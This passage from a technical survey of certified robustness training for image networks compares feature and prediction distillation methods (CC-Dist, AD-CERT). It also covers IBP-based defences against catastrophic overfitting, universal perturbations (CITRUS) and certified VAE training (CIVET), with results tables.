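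new l_i = (1 − α)·a_i + α·l_i, new u_i = (1 − α)·a_i + α·u_i.

It then applies the upper-bound formula to the new intervals. As α goes from 0 to 1, the result rises continuously from the distance at the attack point to IBP's upper bound.

In the two-input example from the first section, IBP bounds each of the last layer's two inputs between 0 and 2. The attack at (1, 1) gives them the values 0 and 2. Suppose the teacher's features are 0 and 1. The distance at the attack point is then 0² + 1² = 1, which is also the true maximum, while IBP's upper bound is 2² + 1² = 5. At α = 0.25, the intervals shrink to [0, 0.5] and [1.5, 2], and the mixed distance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

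The full loss is

CC-Dist = (CC-IBP loss) + β · (mixed feature distance).

De Palma sets β to 5/w, where w is the number of features, so the second term is five times the average squared distance per feature.

The features are mixed this way because CC-IBP amounts to shrinking the same intervals. When both terms use the same α, CC-IBP trains the last layer to classify a box of features correctly, and the distance term pulls that box towards the teacher's features.

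In practice, the match matters less than this suggests. At 2/255, where α is 0.01, using only the distance at the attack point gave 81.74% natural and 64.22% certified accuracy, compared with 81.55% and 64.60% for the mixture. Even the distance on the unchanged image gave 81.52% and 64.50%. IBP's upper bound alone did worse, at 79.84% and 63.93%, and needed a β 10,000 times smaller. At 8/255, where α is 0.5, the versions differed by less than 1.3 points in natural accuracy and about half a point in certified accuracy. These are single runs, and De Palma acknowledges that more seeds could change the order. The mixture's main practical advantage is that the same β works at both radii.

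### Results with and without a teacher

The teachers are trained against a ten-step PGD attack, for 100 epochs on TinyImageNet and 30 on the other datasets. The table compares them with networks trained with and without distillation. Adversarial accuracy is measured with AutoAttack. Because verifying the teachers takes so long, De Palma compared them with the students on only the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

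| Benchmark | Network | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Certified, first 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.51% | 68.56% | 63.50% | – |
| | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% | 64.4% |
| | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | – | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.46% | 36.59% | 35.42% | – |
| | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% | 35.8% |
| | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | – | 0.0% |
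| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.28% | 30.12% | 26.53% | – |
| | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 32.30% | 27.88% | 32.6% |
| | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | – | 17.4% |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | CC-IBP | 25.94% | 16.51% | 13.69% | – |
| | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 17.87% | 13.96% | 5.6% |
| | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | – | 0.0% |

Distillation improved all three accuracies on every benchmark, though by very little at 8/255. Averaged over repeated runs, natural and certified accuracy rose by 1.76 and 0.92 points at 2/255, by 2.55 and 1.16 points on TinyImageNet, and by 2.21 and 0.56 points on ImageNet. The TinyImageNet networks in the table use different values of α, but CC-Dist still led in natural accuracy (44.08%) and certified accuracy (27.40%) when α was the same.

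The TinyImageNet teacher is unusual because the verifier certified more than half as many images for it as for its student. The radius is small, and the teacher was trained with a stronger ℓ1 penalty than the other teachers, which may have made it easier to verify.

De Palma also adapted the method to three other losses. For SABR, the distance uses IBP's bounds on the small box. For MTL-IBP, it uses the same mixture as CC-Dist, although the exact match with the classification loss no longer holds. For IBP-R, it uses the distance at the attack point. All three benefited from distillation, with β again at 5/w.

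The method also improved natural and certified accuracy in two other kinds of network at 2/255, with CROWN as the verifier. In a CNN7 that used the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, natural accuracy rose from 71.29% to 72.38% and certified accuracy from 47.39% to 49.42%. In an 18-layer residual network, the gains were 0.6 and 0.75 points, respectively.

Training the teacher adds 37 minutes to a training time of about four and a half hours on CIFAR-10, but it adds nearly ten hours on TinyImageNet, increasing total training time by almost 70%. The estimated verification time was 55% to 75% longer for the distilled networks, depending on the benchmark.

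These gains are somewhat uncertain because De Palma chose each teacher by its student's accuracy on the test images, an extra choice that CC-IBP does not have. Kaulen and colleagues also got gains of this size for SABR and MTL-IBP by tuning them without a teacher. Their search did not include distillation, so it is unclear how much a fully tuned network would still gain from a teacher.

### What the teacher has to provide

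De Palma tested several other ways of using a teacher at 2/255:

| Variant | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Teacher trained without attacks | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Teacher's features on the attacked image | 81.39% | 64.15% |
| Features from one layer earlier | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Teacher's logits instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |

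A student whose teacher had no adversarial training reached almost the same natural accuracy as one with a robust teacher, but its certified accuracy was a point below that of CC-IBP. The teacher therefore has to be robust to improve certified accuracy, even though CC-Dist uses only its features on unchanged images. This is probably because an ordinary network's features depend on details that small changes can disrupt, so a student that copies them becomes less robust too.

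A more accurate teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual teacher had 50.90% natural accuracy, almost four points more than the CNN7 teacher, and also resisted attacks better. Its student reached 43.03% natural and 26.09% certified accuracy, each about a point lower than the CNN7 teacher's student. The residual teacher had trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so its architecture may not be the cause of the student's lower accuracy.

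### Distilling predictions instead of features

Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, which distils the teacher's predictions. A network's logits determine a probability for each class. AD-CERT compares the teacher's probabilities on the unchanged image with the student's probabilities at an attack point:

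AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(teacher, student under attack) + α · (IBP loss).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The loss is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the correct label in the adversarial part. CC-Dist keeps the label in both parts of its classification loss and adds a separate term for the teacher, and this term also contains IBP bounds.

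The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the logit differences become more negative, so it never reaches a minimum. Replacing the label with the teacher's probabilities gives a KL term that is minimized when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives the right class 90% and a wrong class 9%, the best logit difference for that wrong class is ln(0.09/0.90) ≈ −2.3, and the KL term pushes a more negative difference back up. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. It may also help keep the bounds tight, since very large logit differences tend to require large weights.

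AD-CERT is not an expressive loss in the strict sense, because at α = 0 it does not equal the adversarial loss and can exceed the worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher assigns the correct class a probability of 60%, and the student assigns it 99% at the worst permitted input. The worst-case loss is then 0.01, but the KL term is 1.18.

Melis and colleagues showed that a student trained without the IBP loss has to match the teacher's predictions under attack to become as robust as the teacher. At 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% adversarial accuracy. A student that matched its predictions only on unchanged images had 30.72%, and one that matched them under attack had 73.62%. CC-Dist can use unchanged images because CC-IBP already trains the student to be robust.

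Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on the CTBENCH code, so the MTL-IBP results of Mao and colleagues are a reasonable baseline, although the verifiers differ:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Certified accuracy (the second figure in each cell) rises by 0.4 to 0.7 points. On TinyImageNet, natural accuracy rises too, by four points, but the comparison there is weak because Kaulen and colleagues improved on earlier MTL-IBP results by about two points in both accuracies through tuning alone.

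### Features or predictions?

Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teachers, code and verifier:

| Benchmark | Method | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
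| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

CC-Dist had higher natural accuracy on all three benchmarks, and AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy, but both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. At 2/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy was almost five points below De Palma's own result, while its adversarial accuracy was less than a point lower. The network was therefore about as robust as the original but much harder to certify. A larger α or a smaller β might have made it easier to certify.

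Melis and colleagues point out that α and the ℓ1 penalty matched the original CC-Dist settings, so the teacher is the main difference. But when they tried four teachers at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. Other differences in training or verification may have contributed to the gap at 2/255.

The logit experiment in the previous table gave the opposite ranking, with features ahead of logits by about a point in both accuracies. It added the teacher's logits to CC-IBP but kept the correct label in the attack part, so it did not test AD-CERT's main change. Each method has so far done better in its author's own code, and nobody has tuned both equally.

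The best evidence for AD-CERT is at 8/255, where CC-Dist gains almost nothing over CC-IBP. Over three seeds, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 34.68%, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.32 points. Their natural accuracies were nearly equal. MTL-IBP averaged 35.05%, but its standard deviation of 0.90 points is larger than AD-CERT's lead over it.

Much of this gain may not come from the teacher's robustness. In single runs at 8/255, certified accuracy was 34.80% with CC-IBP, 35.37% with AD-CERT and an ordinary teacher, and 35.85% with AD-CERT and a robust teacher. An ordinary teacher was therefore enough for more than half of the improvement, perhaps because probabilities are softer targets than labels.

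### Poor features or tight bounds?

The teacher and student in CC-Dist have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the student's lower natural accuracy. Part of the gap exists because certified training learns worse features than it needs to, and part because accurate features are hard to combine with bounds tight enough for verification. Distillation improves natural accuracy without reducing certified accuracy, so the size of that improvement is a rough lower bound on the first part.

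| Benchmark | Natural accuracy, teacher minus CC-IBP (points) | Recovered by CC-Dist (points) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.72 | 2.04 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.70 | 0.67 | 3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5.90 | 2.50 | 42% |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | 14.36 | 2.23 | 16% |

The estimate is least affected by looser bounds at 2/255, where distillation raised the IBP loss by only 6%. The IBP loss rose by about 50% on TinyImageNet and 65% on ImageNet, so looser bounds may explain some of the improvement there. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because loosening the bounds at 2/255 by lowering CC-IBP's α had raised natural accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

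A better teacher or distillation method might close more of the gap, but De Palma's tests of different values of β suggest a limit. At 2/255, pulling the student harder towards the teacher kept raising natural and adversarial accuracy, but certified accuracy fell beyond a certain β. Certified accuracy began to fall at a smaller β with only IBP and CROWN as verifiers than with branch-and-bound, so the limit depends on the verifier. A stronger verifier would let the student follow the teacher more closely.

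At 8/255, natural accuracy improved only for intermediate values of β, so a stronger pull toward the teacher did not bring the student closer to the teacher's 78%. AD-CERT reached 53.69% natural accuracy at this radius, slightly below the 53.80% for CC-IBP in the same code. Most of the loss in natural accuracy at the larger radius therefore probably comes from the need for tight bounds, which a teacher does not remove.

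## Do mixed losses help with other kinds of robustness?

Researchers have also used mixed losses for goals other than certifying a classifier one image at a time. Three such goals are resisting attacks without a certificate, resisting a single perturbation that has to fool the classifier on many images, and limiting the errors of a network that reconstructs images. All three uses limit IBP's influence, either by weighting its loss against an adversarial loss or by applying it only to small boxes around attack points.

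### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every update needs several attack steps. FGSM needs only one, but training with it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks.

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image and jumps straight to a corner of the box. This works if the loss is close to linear within the box, but a network can learn to make it curved. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, the original input is 0, and the logit difference is

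d = 4·ReLU(x + 0.25) − 8·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2.

At x = 0, d is −1 and rising, so FGSM steps to x = 1, where d is −1 again. It misses the peak at x = 0.5, where d is +1 and the prediction is wrong. PGD with steps of 0.25 would find the peak. Training against FGSM does nothing to remove this peak and may create others like it, because such peaks lower the loss at the corner where FGSM lands.

IBP covers the whole box, so it cannot miss a peak. Here its upper bound is +3, and reducing the weight of 4 lowers both the bound and the peak. In their study of empirical robustness, De Palma and colleagues tested whether adding IBP to a single-step attack prevents the collapse.

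De Palma and colleagues first trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. With FGSM alone at a radius of 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to near zero about halfway through training. At 24/255, it was zero by the third epoch. Both Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii. At 8/255, the smallest tested coefficients that worked were 0.03 for Exp-IBP and 10⁻⁸ for MTL-IBP. They chose these values on the test images, so the experiment mainly shows that prevention is possible.

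They also tested whether the IBP term is needed to prevent collapse in ordinary certified training, where most CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP networks use a single-step attack. When they trained CNN7 with that attack alone, AutoAttack accuracy was 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. The best published networks with an IBP term reached 36.50% and 94.02%. On TinyImageNet, training with the attack alone caused no collapse, so the IBP term was not needed to prevent it.

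A simpler remedy would be to stop training before the collapse. De Palma and colleagues tested this with N-FGSM, a stronger single-step attack that adds random noise before the step and does not clip the result to the box. For the residual network on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, the best version from N-FGSM training averaged 12.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Exp-IBP averaged 15.88% at the end of training. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, stopping early gave 4.34%, slightly better than Exp-IBP's 3.74%.

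### Why depth changes the settings

IBP bounds grow with every layer, so the same coefficient has very different effects in shallow and deep networks. The table gives the average IBP loss before training, the α that De Palma and colleagues chose for Exp-IBP, and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. Exp-IBP uses N-FGSM as its attack, and PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten steps.

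| Network | Initial IBP loss | α | Exp-IBP | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.02 | 13.67% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN7 | 870,000 | 0.2 | 14.50% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| Five-layer convolutional | 11,000 | 0.4 | 15.26% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

Exp-IBP did best on the shallowest network, where it matched PGD-10. De Palma and colleagues think this is because a deep network has to give up more robustness to reduce its much larger bounds.

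MTL-IBP is harder to tune on deep networks than Exp-IBP, because its loss explodes along with the bounds. Even at α = 10⁻⁸, which De Palma and colleagues used for the residual network, the initial IBP loss would add 220 million to the training loss. To keep training stable, they gradually increased both α and the radius of the IBP box from zero.

This did not always work. On photographs of house numbers at 12/255, N-FGSM alone did not collapse, but adding MTL-IBP with a coefficient of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ made the network more vulnerable to collapse. De Palma and colleagues left MTL-IBP out of their later experiments for this reason.

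### Comparison with multi-step attacks

Longer training helped Exp-IBP on CIFAR-10. The next table shows CNN7's natural accuracy, then its AutoAttack accuracy, after 160 epochs. De Palma and colleagues designed an alternative, ForwAbs, that takes one pass through the network instead of IBP's two. It penalizes the width that the output box would have if every ReLU passed on its input unchanged. In the two-input example from the first section, this gives d a radius of 12, compared with 3 for IBP.

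| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28% / 37.76% | 62.38% / 7.13% | 57.46% / 0.23% | 29.07% / 0.02% |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30% / 38.44% | 31.30% / 20.72% | 23.03% / 14.79% | 6.85% / 3.25% |
| ForwAbs | 74.26% / 37.92% | 46.54% / 17.61% | 30.15% / 14.39% | 16.85% / 4.31% |
| IBP | 39.37% / 29.43% | 31.65% / 21.72% | 23.51% / 16.73% | 7.29% / 3.78% |
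| PGD-5 | 79.81% / 37.32% | 64.07% / 18.19% | 49.31% / 11.47% | 28.53% / 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 77.07% / 40.14% | 58.44% / 21.13% | 39.99% / 15.14% | 23.56% / 6.15% |

On CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP resists attacks better than PGD-5 at every radius and takes slightly less time per epoch. At 8/255, with α = 0.005, it gains 0.7 points of accuracy under attack over N-FGSM alone but loses one point of natural accuracy. It is still 1.7 points behind PGD-10 under attack, and its bounds are still far too loose for IBP to certify any image at that radius.

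The evidence for mixing is weaker at the two larger radii. Plain IBP, which uses no attack, beats both Exp-IBP and PGD-10 there, and the accuracies are very low. A network that always predicts the same class gets 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, and Exp-IBP gets only 14.79% at 24/255. Its natural accuracy is also 17 points below PGD-10's. De Palma and colleagues tuned for AutoAttack accuracy alone, but on the residual network at 20/255 they found that smaller coefficients could reduce catastrophic overfitting with little loss of natural accuracy.

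On CIFAR-100, both multi-step methods were clearly better than the IBP-based methods. ELLE-A, a regulariser designed to keep the loss close to linear within the box, also beat the IBP-based methods at every radius. On CIFAR-10, however, the IBP-based methods matched or beat ELLE-A at radii of 20/255 and above.

These comparisons also depend on how well the adversarial baseline is trained. In CTBENCH, SABR and MTL-IBP resisted slightly more attacks than PGD training at 8/255. But the PGD-10 network in the table beats CTBENCH's PGD network on the same architecture by more than four points, so certified training's apparent lead came from a weak baseline. One difference is that De Palma and colleagues regularised their network with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, instead of the ℓ1 penalty.

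### One change for many images

An attacker who cannot compute a new change for every input may look for a universal perturbation, one fixed change that fools many inputs. This is a weaker threat than a separate change for each input. Suppose images A and B can each be fooled, but no single change fools both. Accuracy on the two images is then 0% if the attacker can change each one separately, but 50% under the worst universal perturbation.

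Ordinary robust training minimises the average loss when each image gets its own worst permitted perturbation. Universal robustness only requires minimising the average loss when the same worst-case perturbation is applied to every image. The second loss is never larger than the first, so certified training for single images also protects against universal perturbations, but it may regularise more than necessary.

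Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, introduced CITRUS, which trains each image against attacks on the other images in its batch. With the batches of five that they used, it works as follows:

1. For each image, run PGD for 20 steps to find a change that raises its loss.
2. Add the changes found for the other four images to this image, and place a small SABR-style box around each of the four results.
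3. Compute the IBP loss on each box, add the four losses, and update the weights.

When training on an image, CITRUS leaves out that image's own attack because a change that fools only one image is not universal. Any change that fools this image and at least one other is among the changes that fool the other images. Xu and Singh prove that, if such shared changes exist, training against all changes that fool the other images covers the worst shared change. CITRUS only samples that set, using one small box per image, so its loss is unsound.

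Xu and Singh divided the test set into groups of five images. For each group, an incomplete verifier computed a guaranteed minimum for the share of images classified correctly under the worst single change applied to all five. The average of these minimums is the certified universal accuracy. The table gives natural accuracy followed by certified universal accuracy. Xu and Singh label the third method TAPS, but its natural accuracies are those published for STAPS.

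| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 59.41% | 48.94% / 39.05% | 25.92% / 18.50% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 65.38% | 52.38% / 41.57% | 28.85% / 21.53% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 66.62% | 52.82% / 40.90% | 28.98% / 24.71% |
| CITRUS | 83.45% / 66.98% | 63.12% / 39.88% | 35.62% / 26.27% |

CITRUS has the highest natural accuracy in all three columns, by up to 10.3 points. It also has the highest certified universal accuracy in two of them, but at 8/255 it is 1.7 points below SABR.

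In a controlled test at 8/255, the gain came from leaving out the box around each image's own attack. When Xu and Singh added that box, natural accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified universal accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. The loss on the added box was much larger than the losses on the other four, so it dominated training and produced a network similar to SABR's.

Better tuning has since weakened the case for CITRUS on TinyImageNet. If a network classifies an image correctly under every permitted change, it also does so under a universal one, so universal accuracy is at least as high as ordinary certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP network with 39.80% natural accuracy has 30.45% ordinary certified accuracy, so it beats CITRUS on both natural and universal accuracy without training for universal perturbations. However, nobody has tuned CITRUS as thoroughly,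 and on CIFAR-10 the ordinary certified accuracies do not settle the comparison.

Training CITRUS at 8/255 took about 20 hours, five times as long as SABR on the same hardware, and the time grows with the square of the batch size. The bounds are still necessary for a certificate. The best adversarial training method for universal perturbations reached 94.91% natural accuracy at this radius, but only 1.51% certified universal accuracy.

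### Networks that reconstruct images

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its encoder computes a mean and standard deviation for each of several latent variables. The VAE draws a random value for each variable, and its decoder turns these values into an image. An attacker tries to change the input so that the reconstruction is badly wrong.

Because the output is random, a certificate for a VAE bounds the error with a stated probability. CIVET, the method that Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, introduced, computes such a bound in three stages:

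1. IBP propagates the input box through the encoder, which gives a range for each mean and standard deviation.
2. CIVET chooses a latent box that contains at least 95%, say, of the probability for every distribution within those ranges.
3. IBP propagates the latent box through the decoder and bounds the reconstruction error.

For example, if one latent variable has a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2, the box from −3.54 to 4.54 contains at least 95% of the probability for any mean and standard deviation in those ranges. Training uses three latent boxes, covering 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability, and weights each by the probability it adds (0.65, 0.15 and 0.15). This keeps the widest box, which has the loosest bounds, from dominating the loss.

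The original method propagates the full input box. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a SABR box with a tenth of the radius, placed around an attack aimed at maximising the reconstruction error. The table gives the mean squared error on unchanged images and a certified bound on that error under attack, which holds with 95% probability. Lower is better for both.

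| Training | Error on unchanged images | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.2098 |
| PGD | 0.0043 | 0.0760 |
| CIVET, full box | 0.0062 | 0.0153 |
| CIVET, SABR box | 0.0054 | 0.0151 |

The small box reduced the error on unchanged images by 13%, closing more than a third of the gap between CIVET and ordinary training. The certified bound improved by about 1%, which could easily be chance, since Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

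It is still surprising that the bound did not get worse, because the verifier also relied on IBP, and in classifiers the accuracy that IBP can certify falls quickly as SABR's boxes shrink. A likely reason the bound did not get worse is that a smaller input box narrows the ranges of the means and standard deviations but does not remove the randomness. The latent box must still be wide enough to contain most of the random values, so training keeps the decoder's bounds tight.

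### Beyond small image models

The comparisons that isolate the effect of mixing use images of at most 64 × 64 pixels and networks of at most 18 layers. Xu and colleagues also trained a VAE that predicts the properties of wireless channels, using 10,000 measurements from a room with reflectors and obstacles. Training with CIVET greatly improved the VAE's certified performance, but Xu and colleagues used full boxes for this network, so the result does not show whether an attack would have helped.

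Depth is a likely obstacle to using larger models, because all three uses rely on IBP. Before training, the 18-layer network's IBP loss was already more than ten billion times that of CNN7. Having more classes may also be an obstacle, since De Palma and colleagues attribute the poor results on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes. They also suggest that the residual network may lack the capacity to both keep its bounds tight and resist attacks.
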